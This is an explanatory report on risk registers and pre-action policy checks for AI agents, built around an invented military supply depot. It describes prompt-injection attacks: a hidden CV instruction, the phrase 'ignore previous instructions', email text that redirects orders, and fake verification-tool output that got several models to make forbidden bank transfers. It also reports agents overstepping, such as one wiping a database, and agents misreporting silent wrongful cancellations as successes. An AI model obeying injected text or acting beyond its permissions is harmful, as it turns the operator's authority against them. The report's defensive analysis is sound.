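# Risk registers and policy checks for AI agents, with their use in defence and government

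## How an AI agent acts and where its actions can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools. A language model by itself produces only text. Tools connect that text to other systems, so the model's output can query a database, send a message, place an order or run code. Programmers were the first to adopt agents, and businesses, government departments and armed forces now use them too.

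Organisations control AI agents with risk registers and policies. A risk register lists risks, each with a score, an owner and the measures taken against it, and people review it every few weeks or months. A policy is a set of written or coded rules on which actions an agent may take and under what conditions, and software can check every action against it. In the register, an organisation decides which actions concern it and names someone responsible for them. The policy checks apply that decision while the agent is working.

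In a hypothetical example, a military depot runs a supply agent with four tools, which read suppliers' emails, look up stock, place orders and release shipments.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a storekeeper at the depot types an instruction to deal with the morning's supplier mail and to reorder brake pads if fewer than 40 sets remain. The program around the model, called the runtime, sends the model this instruction and a list of the four tools, with each tool's name, description and required input format. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names the mail tool and the folder to open. Nothing has happened in the outside world yet. *How tool use works*, developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

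The runtime takes the folder name from the model's tool call, fetches the messages from the mail server and sends the model a second request containing the storekeeper's instruction, the tool call and the text of the emails. The model's second call is a stock query for brake pads. The runtime runs the query and returns the result, 12 sets. The third call orders 200 sets at the price a supplier quoted in one of the emails. The fourth releases a crate of faulty pads that the supplier wants back. The loop ends when the model's reply contains only text for the storekeeper and no tool call.

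The coding agent Codex runs on the same cycle. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which runs from the user's instruction to the agent's final reply. The user doesn't see most of these calls as they happen unless the runtime shows them.

A customer can stop only the tool calls that pass through a program it controls. The depot owns the runtime that runs its tools. But Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and usually reports a call to the customer's program only after the call has finished.

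### Four places for a check

An organisation can intervene after the model requests a tool call and before the tool runs. *Agentao* (2026), by Jin, Jiao and Tong, who work at bodies of China's Ministry of Public Security and at the country's police university, describes a runtime designed around this point. The runtime gives each proposed call an identifier, then applies the policy to the tool's name, its inputs and the state of the session. The policy can allow the call, deny it, or prompt, which means that a person must confirm the call before it runs. After a denial, the tool does not run, and the model receives a message about the refusal and can try something else. After an allowed call, the runtime cleans the result, for instance by removing sensitive material, before the model receives it.

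On the depot agent's path the checks fall at these points:

| Point | When it comes | Example at the depot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-action check | After the model proposes a call, before the tool runs | Software refuses an order to a firm that is not on the approved list |
| Human approval | When the pre-action check sends the call to a person | A dispatch officer confirms or rejects the release of a crate |
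| Post-action check | After the tool has run | Software compares the order in the purchasing system with the order that passed the first check |
| Log | Throughout | The runtime records the call, the decision, the name of the approver and the result |

Only the first two can prevent a mistake. A post-action check finds a mistake after it has happened, which helps if someone can still cancel the order or call back the lorry. It is still needed because a call can pass every earlier check and then go wrong in the system that receives it. Jin and colleagues concede that their runtime cannot guarantee how an outside service behaves once a request has gone out. They offer no formal proof of safety, and they assume that the runtime and the computer it runs on are trustworthy.

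They require every executed call to leave a log record of the decision, then of the start, then of the completion or failure. A start with no recorded end marks a call that someone should look into. Refused calls also leave a record of the decision. Without these records, nobody can establish which call or decision caused an accident, a threat that Jin and colleagues list as "repudiation".

Human approval is the check that depends most on how people behave. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied users of its coding agent Claude Code, which by default waits for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic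 interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That interpretation is fair for programming, where a user can usually undo the last change, but it applies poorly to actions that cannot be undone.

### Why acting differs from answering

A chatbot's wrong answer does harm when somebody believes it and acts on it, so that person has a chance to catch the error first. A tool call takes effect when it runs, without anyone having to act on it. The storekeeper may notice if the depot agent reports the wrong stock figure, but a crate the agent releases by mistake is already on the road.

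Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic and had Claude classify them. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, and a typical example was an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). Claude judged each call in isolation, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulations or whether a person reviewed them later. The average is a poor guide to a depot because nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Two of the depot agent's four tools change something outside the computer, and one of those changes is hard to reverse.

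The other difference is that the agent acts on the depot's authority, not its own. It places orders through an account the depot gave it, and the purchasing system accepts them because the account is valid. This creates a weakness that security engineers have long called the confused deputy problem, in which someone without certain privileges tricks a program that has them into using them on that person's behalf.

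Language models are unusually easy to trick by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads to make it act against its user or operator. For example, a job applicant might put invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve them for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text, with no firm boundary between them.

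The CV example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it completely by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues that such a complete fix may never exist for language models, because they only predict the next piece of text. Filters for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" do little, because an attacker can reword the message endlessly. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that it will sometimes obey the wrong person. When it does, the attacker can do whatever they could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

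It follows that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has, a rule David C passes on from an online discussion. The depot would not let a stranger with an email address release its shipments, so an agent that is reading strangers' emails should not hold the release tool either. But the depot bought the agent to read the mail and act on it, and applying the rule strictly removes much of the agent's use. Most of the checks in the table above are meant to keep the agent useful while accepting a smaller danger. David C accepts that some danger will remain, and adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate it.

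### The risk register

Governments used risk registers to decide how much risk to accept long before they had AI agents. *The Orange Book*, the UK's general guidance on risk management across government, tells officials to state each risk as a cause, an event and a consequence. In one of its examples, a department fails to monitor a supplier's finances (the cause), has no plan when the supplier collapses (the event) and pays more as a result (the consequence). Officials should not enter the consequence alone or restate an objective as a failure, as in "failure to deliver supplies", because neither identifies anything a person could fix. Once controls are in place, officials decide whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable. If it is not, they do more to reduce it.

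The UK government applied this method to AI in its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (8 September 2026). It defines a risk as "a potential future event that affects your objectives and impacts the outcomes". Teams look for risks under nine headings: financial, legal and regulatory, transparency, fairness, accountability, redress, technical robustness, security, and people and the environment. They score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5%, 2 means 5% to 20%, 3 means 20% to 50%, 4 means 50% to 80%, and 5 means anything higher. Impact has several scales. On the financial scale, a loss under £10,000 scores 1, a loss between £200,000 and £1 million scores 4, and anything larger scores 5. On the delay scale, anything over 24 hours scores 5.

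Teams then compare the score with the organisation's risk appetite, meaning the amount of risk it is willing to take, and choose among four treatments: avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to someone better placed to manage it, or accept it. A department may use its existing register as long as it keeps track of risks, mitigations and owners. One row for the depot agent, with invented entries under the columns that UK government projects commonly use, could read:

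| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The agent reads mail from any sender and also holds the tool that releases shipments |
| Event | Hidden instructions in an email make the agent send good parts to a false returns address |
| Consequence | The depot loses parts worth £300,000 and a unit waits more than a day for replacements |
| Category | Security |
| Owner | Head of dispatch |
| Likelihood × impact | 3 × 5 = 15 |
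| Target score | 5 |
| Treatment | Limit: a dispatch officer approves every release |
| Residual score | 2 × 5 = 10 |

The money alone would give an impact of 4, but the delay gives 5. The toolkit lets a team either weight the outcomes or take the highest score, as the depot does here.

The likelihood score is harder to defend. *AI Risk Management Toolkit* acknowledges that AI projects lack historical data and recommends combining past records, model testing, expert judgement and trials. Its probability bands also don't specify a time period, which makes a large difference for an agent that handles mail all day. Suppose the depot receives 50 hostile emails a year and each has a 1% chance of success. The likelihood scores 1 per email but 3 per year, because the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

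By the same arithmetic, if the officer catches three out of four bad releases, the yearly chance falls to about 12% and the likelihood to 2, as in the table. The officer has to catch nine out of ten to bring the chance below 5% and the score down to the target. This calculation treats the emails as independent attempts, which understates the depot's risk if, as David C expects, attackers refine their messages as they go. The 1% is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent take the forbidden action. Test harnesses measure it by attacking an agent on purpose before deployment.

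The row is therefore unfinished. Its residual score of 10 is above the target of 5, so the head of dispatch must do more, for example take the release tool away whenever the agent has read outside mail, or argue to a senior officer for a higher target. The toolkit's appetite scale runs from "averse" to "eager", and a department that is averse on security has no tolerance for prompt injection that causes loss to the government. If David C is right that nobody can rule the attack out, such a department could not run this agent on suppliers' mail.

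One of the toolkit's suggested treatments for poor accuracy suits agents badly. It proposes telling end users that they rely on the system's outputs at their own risk and must verify them, which it classes as a transfer of the risk. A chatbot's user has an answer to verify, but when an agent releases a crate, the storekeeper can verify nothing until the crate has gone, unless the runtime holds the call for approval. The toolkit is meant for AI of every kind, and none of its nine headings is specifically about tools or permissions. Singapore has a register made for agents, with its own scoring method.

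## Singapore's risk register for agents

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, which consists of a risk register for AI agents and a method for scoring it. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, and Lee works at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

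The register starts with what an agent can do by itself, such as spending money or running code, and treats the choice of products as secondary. Several rival search tools give an agent much the same power, while a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub gives it many different powers, so separate rules for each tool would be inconsistent and soon out of date. People without technical training can also see the danger in an agent that makes payments, and they are often the ones who know what a wrong payment would cost.

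### How a risk enters the register

Each entry links the element of the system where the problem starts to a failure mode and a hazard, which is the kind of harm that follows.

Elements fall into three groups. Components are the parts of a single agent: its model, tools, instructions and memory. Design covers how an organisation puts agents together, including how they are linked, what permissions each has and how they are monitored. Capabilities are the actions an agent can carry out without help. Khoo and colleagues list thirteen, including planning, business transactions, internet search, running code and changing system settings.

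The register also lists three failure modes. In agent failure, the agent performs badly or pursues the wrong aim without outside interference. In external manipulation, an outsider tricks the agent, for instance by prompt injection. In tool or resource malfunction, something the agent relies on breaks, proves inadequate or comes under an attacker's control. The register lists nine hazards. Four concern security (harm to data, applications, networks, and identity and access systems) and five concern safety, from illegal activity to the spread of false information.

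In one of the paper's examples, an agent overwhelms a database with clumsy or repeated queries. The element is the capability to manage files and data, the failure mode is agent failure, and the hazards are to applications and networks. When a malicious website plants instructions in the text an agent reads, the element is internet access, the failure mode is external manipulation, and any of the hazards may result.

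A team could combine the 20 elements (four components, three design features and thirteen capabilities) with three failure modes and nine hazards to write 540 risks. Many would make no sense: instructions, for example, are only text and cannot malfunction as a tool can. Khoo and colleagues therefore suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. Their draft register contains 46 risks. Eighteen come from components and design and apply to every agent as a baseline, while the other 28 apply only to agents with the matching capability.

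### Scales, threshold and controls

A team first drops the risks tied to capabilities its agent lacks, then scores each remaining risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Impact, from minimal to catastrophic, depends on the field, the use, the sensitivity of the data and how much else relies on the system. For example, an invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but unacceptable in a legal document. Likelihood, from very rare to very likely, depends on how easily someone can reproduce the failure and how much access an attacker needs. Khoo and colleagues give no percentages for the likelihood scores, whereas the UK toolkit gives a range for each.

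The organisation then sets a relevance threshold, which consists of a minimum impact and a minimum likelihood. A risk that reaches both minimums is relevant, and the team must adopt controls against it. A cautious organisation sets lower minimums, so more risks need controls.

Separate minimums for impact and likelihood can exclude a risk while including one whose scores have a lower product. Multiplying the scores, as the UK toolkit does, would avoid this. Suppose the minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A risk with impact 3 and likelihood 4 is relevant, with a product of 12, but a catastrophic risk with impact 5 and likelihood 3 is not, although its product is 15. An organisation can include the catastrophic risk by lowering the likelihood minimum to 3, but this also includes moderate risks with the same likelihood.

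The draft register links its risks to 88 numbered controls at three levels. Teams must adopt Level 0 (cardinal) controls and should adopt or meaningfully adapt Level 1 (standard) controls. Khoo and colleagues recommend Level 2 (best practice) controls for high-risk systems. Against prompt injection from websites, for example, they propose filtering incoming text for attacks, cleaning web content before it enters the prompt, and using a search service that returns structured results instead of raw pages.

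The levels are still rough. Human approval of high-impact actions is Level 1 as a control against a badly aligned model, but a nearly identical control against an agent choosing the wrong tool is Level 0. Explicit user confirmation of business transactions is also Level 1, so a team may adapt it.

The last step is a review of residual risk, as in the UK method. Khoo and colleagues name two common sources of that risk. A control may have a weakness, as when a filter trained on old attacks misses a new one. Capabilities that are harmless separately may also be dangerous when combined. Khoo and colleagues give no method for scoring residual risk, which they call "intrinsically difficult" to identify because it depends so much on the particular system.

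### A research agent and a coding agent

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical systems. Researcher takes a question, plans a search, reads web pages and writes a report. Vibe Coder lets people who cannot program build a web app by describing it in plain words. It writes and runs the code, then puts the app on a staging server, where people can try it before release.

| | Research agent | Coding agent |
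|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum likelihood | 4 | 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |
| Controls to adopt or adapt | 17 | Not stated |

For the research agent, prompt injection through websites scores 4 for impact, because the harm could spread beyond the system and damage the company's reputation. It scores 5 for likelihood, because the attack has several real precedents and requires no access to the system. For the coding agent, deleting database tables or files scores 3 for impact, because the app stays on the staging server. It scores 4 for likelihood, because a coding tool from Replit wiped a software firm's database in 2025.

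The coding agent has 15 more relevant risks than the research agent, although only 10 more apply to it. Khoo and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of risks and to the lower threshold, which they say reflects a more conservative company. The lower threshold lets in every risk with a likelihood of exactly 3 and an impact of 3 or more. If the coding agent's risks had passed at the research agent's rate of 26%, about 13 would be relevant. The other 12 or so come from the lower threshold or from higher scores, but the paper does not include the coding agent's scores, so nobody can tell how many come from each. The deletion risk does not help, since it passes both thresholds with scores of 3 and 4.

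An appendix gives scores for the research agent's risks. Applying the coding agent's lower threshold would not change which of them are relevant, because none combines a likelihood of 3 with an impact of 3 or more.

The exact totals are doubtful. The appendix has 28 scored rows for the research agent, 9 of them relevant, but the main text gives totals of 38 and 10. The main text also refers to two relevant risks by numbers higher than any in the register. Counting the register's risks by capability gives 28 that apply to the research agent and 37 that apply to the coding agent. Khoo and colleagues probably shortened or renumbered the register after working out the examples. More risks apply to the coding agent on either count.

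### The depot's orders

The depot agent from the earlier example can place orders at prices that it finds in suppliers' emails. The closest entry in the draft register is "unauthorised execution of business transactions". With invented details, and the coding agent's threshold of 3 and 3, the row could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Element | Capability: business transactions |
| Failure mode | External manipulation: hidden text in an email changes the quantity and price of an order |
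| Hazard | Security: unintended use of the purchasing application |
| Impact | 4: the depot owes money under a binding order and lacks the right parts |
| Likelihood | 3: any sender can try, but there is no known case against this kind of agent |
| Relevance | Relevant |
| Controls | The agent only proposes orders and a separate program places them (Level 1); the storekeeper confirms each one (Level 1); someone confirms unusual orders by another channel, such as a phone call (Level 2) |
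| Residual risk | The storekeeper confirms a false price that looks plausible |

The separate program is the strongest of these controls because it never reads the mail. If it holds a list of approved suppliers and a maximum price and quantity, hidden text can at worst cause a bad order within those limits. This lowers the impact, whereas the dispatch officer's approval of each shipment lowered only the likelihood.

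The likelihood of 3 is open to dispute. Khoo and colleagues gave web-based prompt injection a 5 partly because an attacker needs no access, which is also true of sending an email. But they gave a 3 to leaks of personal information from the research agent, because published attacks had succeeded against language models and not yet against agents of that kind. Either reason applies to the depot. At the research agent's threshold, a 5 would make the risk relevant, while a 3 would remove it from the list along with its controls.

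### How far the scores can be trusted

Scoring these risks takes a lot of judgement. The research agent's appendix twice lists the inability to audit failures because of missing records, with an impact of 1 in one row and 2 in the other. Both scores are below the threshold, so the difference has no effect. The coding agent's deletion risk has a likelihood of 4 out of 5, although Khoo and colleagues describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce.

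A more serious problem is that some scores already include the controls. The use of untrusted models gets a likelihood of 1 because the research agent uses models from trusted providers, but using only trusted models is also the Level 0 control for that risk. The low score marks the risk as irrelevant, so the control drops off the list of things the team must do. No requirement on the list would then rule out swapping in an unvetted model later. Scoring the risk without controls and then with them, as the UK-style row for the depot did, would avoid this.

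Khoo and colleagues state that the framework has not been empirically evaluated and leave that to future work. So there is no evidence yet that two teams would give the same agent similar scores, or that teams using the register have fewer accidents. The framework's support consists of published cases cited for individual risks and two worked examples of hypothetical agents.

The advice to keep only documented risks stops a register from filling up with hundreds of speculative entries that nobody reads. But the register can then leave out risks that have not yet caused harm, because industry cases exist only after somebody has suffered the accident, as Replit's customer did. Academic work reduces this problem, since researchers often demonstrate an attack before criminals use it. It helps less with an unusual system such as a military depot, which researchers may never study.

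The framework addresses risks missing from the register through a residual-risk review and regular updates. Both measures are sensible, but they depend on someone noticing a danger that is not listed. The depot's worst problem is that the agent both reads strangers' mail and can release shipments. Because the register is organised by single elements, a team would have to find this combination during the residual-risk review, where it has the least guidance.

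Another Singapore agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends methods that do not start from a list of past cases. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched its guidance in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reached version 1.5 on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies. It includes threat modelling, in which a team works out step by step how an attacker could compromise its system, and taint tracing, in which the team maps every route that untrusted data can take. A trace of the depot agent would start at the supplier's email and end at the release tool, which would expose the combination at once. Khoo and colleagues had considered such methods and judged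 threat modelling too complex for developers without security training. A register is easier to use across many teams, but threat modelling is better at finding risks the register lacks, so the depot has good reason to do both.

IMDA also advises organisations to release agents gradually and to watch for failures that nobody predicted. GovTech did this with two coding agents, which it released in October 2025 only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase it built central logging and a controlled way to connect to tools, and it is now extending access to other agencies. Tests before release can also replace guesses about how likely a failure is. Google and three Singapore agencies, including GovTech and IMDA, tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. An agent that helped citizens apply for social assistance included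 irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases. Another sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses after a malicious chatbot told it to.

### What developers do

Khoo and colleagues expect developers to declare their agent's capabilities, risks and controls on simple forms, which a central team then checks. The quality of the register therefore depends on how developers think about risk. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who had built agents for users and had worked on the risks. (This Lee is not Khoo's co-author.) Each developer ranked five risks to their own product and drew a diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes and consequences, with the controls on either side.

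Their ranking had little in common with scoring by impact and likelihood. The developers prioritised risks that threatened the product: 14 mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether users would adopt it and 12 failures after release. Several ranked a risk higher because they did not yet know how to reduce it, a factor that neither ARC scale includes. Harm to people outside the product, such as job losses, got much less attention. If such developers filled in the ARC form, their impact scores would probably reflect damage to the product more than damage to the public, and the central team would have to correct for that.

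A ready-made register would help with the developers' complaint that they lack guidance on agents. Nine said agents were too new for their organisation to have established any, so they relied on their own judgement. One spoke of "zero resources available". IBM already had an AI ethics board and company-wide governance software, though the interviewers did not assess how well these covered agents.

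IBM would still face other difficulties after adopting a register. Ten developers had trouble assessing risks. One who worked on a legal agent saw almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct, and without that nobody can measure how often the agent fails. Thirteen found the available controls immature. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because they used language models themselves. And 22 mentioned the engineering work needed to add controls to systems that were already complicated.

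Controls also limited what the agents could do, and 12 developers described a trade-off with performance. One team replaced a flexible agent with a fixed sequence of steps. Another kept its agent's tools but blocked the dangerous combination of a confidential sales database and Google Search. A similar block would stop an agent that has read outside mail from using the depot's release tool.

For a government buyer, the most worrying finding is that 15 developers described limited ownership of risks, for instance because another team had built the component. One saw his job as making the agent as reproducible as possible and the rest as the organisation's responsibility.

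Lee and colleagues caution that all 35 people worked for one company and described their own practice. The counts include only people who raised a subject in conversation, so developers who did not mention ownership may still have had the problem. The sample also leans towards people who already took risk seriously, and developers elsewhere may do less.

### Who is accountable, and when a person must approve

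The draft ARC register has no column for an owner. IMDA refers readers to ARC for a fuller list of controls and focuses more on people's responsibilities. It says the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable for its actions. IMDA divides the work within the organisation among four groups. Leaders decide which uses to permit and which data agents may reach. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Security teams set the basic protections and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users follow the rules and report faults.

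When a supplier provides the agent, IMDA tells the deploying organisation to settle obligations such as security and data protection in the contract. The organisation should also ask for technical features, including logs of tool calls and access keys with narrow permissions. If the supplier cannot provide them, the organisation should consider another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data. This addresses the ownership gap at IBM, because the deployer remains accountable even if another team or firm built the faulty part.

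The advice on identity is weaker. IMDA wants each agent to have its own verifiable identity, tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, but a supervising agent cannot answer to an inquiry. If the depot's agent reported only to another agent, somebody would still have to trace the chain up to the head of dispatch. IMDA is firmer on permissions, and says a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than that person has.

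ARC handles human approval as one control among many, attached to particular risks. IMDA begins with the action and names four kinds that should wait for a person:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or creating a legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders
- unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median
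- anything above a limit that the user has set

At the depot, every release would count as irreversible and every order as a possible liability. These criteria don't include a likelihood score, so a rare but disastrous action is still referred to a person even if the ARC threshold would have removed it.

IMDA also addresses approvers who stop paying attention. It advises short approval requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification for high-risk decisions. It suggests measuring how often approvers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast answers may mean that they approve everything. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because approvers also have little to reject when the agent works well. The depot could check whether its dispatch officer is paying attention by sending the officer some releases that it knows to be wrong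 and counting how many the officer catches. The share caught would replace the guess of three in four that the residual score in the UK-style row depended on.

If no approver is available, or an agent tries something that no policy covers, IMDA advises refusing the action by default. At a military depot, that rule could delay an urgent shipment at night, so the depot would need an officer on call.

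Two companies in IMDA's case studies divide actions in different ways. One, the Chinese technology company Tencent, has a coding agent called CodeBuddy that can read files freely but needs approval to change them. Approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, but approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project, even though shell commands can do far more damage. To limit the danger, CodeBuddy requires new approval for a command that looks suspicious, even if it resembles an approved one.

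Dayos, an automation company, scored every type of request to its IT help desk on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos avoids estimating likelihood, the hardest number to estimate in the ARC method, but its impact scores are still judgements. It rates password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, yet resetting a password for an impostor gives them the account, and a later reset does not recover whatever they copied. IMDA's description of the system includes a yearly saving of $121,000 in licence fees but no error rate for any of the three groups.

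## Fixed rules checked before each tool call

Dayos sorted its help-desk requests in advance, and IMDA lists the kinds of action that should wait for a person. When an agent makes hundreds of calls, software needs to apply such decisions to each one. The simplest way is a fixed rule, a few lines of code that compare the proposed call with stored limits. The rule doesn't use a language model, so the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same result. A cleverly worded email that may persuade a model that an order is urgent can't change a comparison between two numbers.

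### The decision as a function

Jin and colleagues express Agentao's choice to allow, deny or prompt as a function of the tool, the arguments of the call, the state of the session and the policy in force. Each rule in the policy has an outcome and three tests, one each for the tool's name, the arguments and the state. The rule applies only if the call passes all three tests.

The order of the rules matters because the first one that applies decides the outcome. Agentao starts with a built-in list of unsafe actions, which it always denies. It then denies any change to data if the session is read-only, and applies any bans set for the particular run. Finally, it checks the organisation's ordinary rules and the defaults of the chosen mode. A broad permission such as "allow orders" therefore cannot override a narrow ban. If no rule applies, the runtime asks a person to confirm the call when the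 tool's description requires it, and otherwise allows the call. This last step is a weak point because a registered tool may run if nobody remembered to write a rule for it.

For the depot agent, an ordering rule with invented limits could look like this:

```
check place_order(supplier, item, quantity, unit_price):
    if supplier not in approved_suppliers:                  deny
    if unit_price > 1.10 * contract_price[supplier, item]:  deny
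    if spent_today + quantity * unit_price > 10000:         ask
    otherwise:                                              allow
```

The model supplies the four arguments in brackets. The supplier list, the contract prices and the day's spending come from the depot's records. The policy sets the 10% margin and the £10,000 limit. Suppose the contract price of a set of brake pads is £38 and the depot has ordered nothing yet that day.

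| Order the agent proposes | What decides it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 200 sets at £38 from the contracted supplier | The total, £7,600, is under the limit | Allow |
| The same order an hour later, because the agent took a slow reply for a failure | The day's total would reach £15,200 | Ask; the storekeeper spots the duplicate and rejects it |
| 200 sets at £35 from a firm named only in hidden text in an email | The firm is not on the list | Deny |

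The last order is the cheapest of the three, and the rule refuses it anyway.

### A hook that holds each call

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a full system of this kind, the Open Agent Passport. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the software under test. The system enforces its rules at a hook, a point where the runtime pauses to call other code. The runtime passes each proposed tool call to the hook and runs the tool only if the hook returns "allow". Prompt injection can still make the model request a forbidden payment, but the hook is outside the model and checks that request like any other.

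The policy consists of a passport for each agent and a policy pack for each kind of action. The passport records the agent's identity, status, permitted kinds of action and limits. The example passport covers fetching web pages, reading files and making payments, with a maximum of $5,000 per payment and 60 calls a minute. A registry signs the passport cryptographically, and the check verifies the signature at every call. The policy pack for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and denies the refund if the amount is over the agent's limit or the currency or reason is not on its list. APort has published 21 packs.

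For each call, the software goes through these steps:

1. Deny if the passport is not active.
2. Deny if the passport does not include this kind of action.
3. Deny if no policy pack exists for the action.
4. Deny if the registry has not verified the agent's identity to the level that the pack requires.
5. Deny if any rule in the pack applies.
6. Send the call to a person if the passport requires approval.
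7. Otherwise allow it.

APort therefore denies an action that has no policy at the second or third step, while Agentao might let it run. APort's software also denies every call when it cannot reach the checking service, unless the operator has chosen otherwise. The sixth step is in the specification, but APort's own software does not implement it, so an organisation that wants human approval has to build that part itself.

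Every decision, including a refusal, produces a signed log entry with the agent, the tool, the arguments, the decision and the time. In 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds on APort's servers, not counting the network trip to them. A version on the customer's own machine took 174 milliseconds because it started a separate Python process for each check. Uchibeke compares these times with tools that take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds to run, so staff at a depot would hardly notice the delay.

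### What the bank contest tested

APort ran a public contest in which people tried to talk a simulated banking agent into transferring money. The contest had five levels, each with a different passport. At the lowest level, where the passport allowed payments to anyone, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the highest, none of 879 did, and nobody won the $5,000 prize. Uchibeke presents the contrast as evidence that a fixed policy still works when the model's judgement fails.

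The two figures don't support that much. The highest level's passport granted no right to make payments, so the software refused every transfer, as it would have for an honest customer. At the lowest level the policy permitted what the attackers asked for, so they succeeded without breaking any coded rule. Participants also chose which levels to attempt. The top-level result does show that the hook worked as built through 1,911 decisions while people competed for money to get past it.

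*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), a follow-up six months later, is a much better test. It replayed 4,371 of the contest's attacks on 14 current models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with and without the check. The three middle levels allowed payments to either one or three named recipients, so the agent could make both permitted and forbidden transfers. Money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. The check still let payments through, and 25,370 of the runs with it included a successful one. It denied 187 of the 25,640 transfers that the models requested, 148 of them because of the recipient.

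Current models kept to the list on their own in more than 99.8% of runs, and a few people caused the failures. All 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions at these levels, and 67 of them came from a single session. Because runs in the same session are not independent, Uchibeke calculates the upper bound for the observed rate of zero per session, which is 0.38%.

One trick accounted for 112 of the 140. The attackers typed text that imitated the output of the bank's verification tool, as if it had already approved the payee. This worked at least once on half of the 14 models. It never worked against the check, because the check ignored the conversation and compared the actual recipient with the list. Fixed rules work best against attacks like this one, which give the model false information.

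The test included no ordinary customers, so it gives no estimate of how often the check would refuse an honest payment. The 25,370 payments all went to permitted recipients, but every request came from an attack, and Uchibeke did not judge whether any of the payments was legitimate.

### Gates that raised task success

Developers at IBM described controls as reducing performance, but *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a case where controls improved it. The paper uses the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has booking tools and a written policy. The benchmark scores a run by whether the database is correct at the end.

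The airline's tools are permissive. For example, the cancellation tool checks that a booking exists but not whether its fare allows cancellation. If the agent fails to apply the policy, the tool cancels the booking without returning an error, and the agent reports success. Of the failures Reddy and colleagues observed, 78% were silent in this way.

They put four gates in front of the tools. A gate is a short function that reads the proposed call and the current database and then allows or rejects the call. It cannot change any data, and it calls no model. The four gates reject:

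- cancelling a booking that is not eligible under the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken
- charging wrongly for bags, or removing bags against the policy
- changing the number of passengers
- changing any record that the agent has not read in the same session

When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If a gate crashes, the call goes through, whereas APort's software would deny it.

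Each of the 50 tasks ran five times with the gates and five times without, using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The success rate rose from 29.6% (74 of 250 runs) without the gates to 42.0% (105 of 250) with them. A repeat with fresh random seeds and 15 runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The estimated chance of solving a task five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%, which matters more than the overall success rate to an organisation that gives an agent the same job every day.

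Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. The gates also helped the stronger GPT-5.2, raising its success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the margin of error includes gains close to zero.

Refusals can raise success because they stop wrongful cancellations that would make the final database incorrect, and the agent can still take the right action afterwards. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a refund that the policy forbids. The agents handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them. The gate took its facts from the database, so the customer's false information did not affect the result.

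Reddy and colleagues then audited each gate, including a fifth they had left out of the main set. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also does not make the call.

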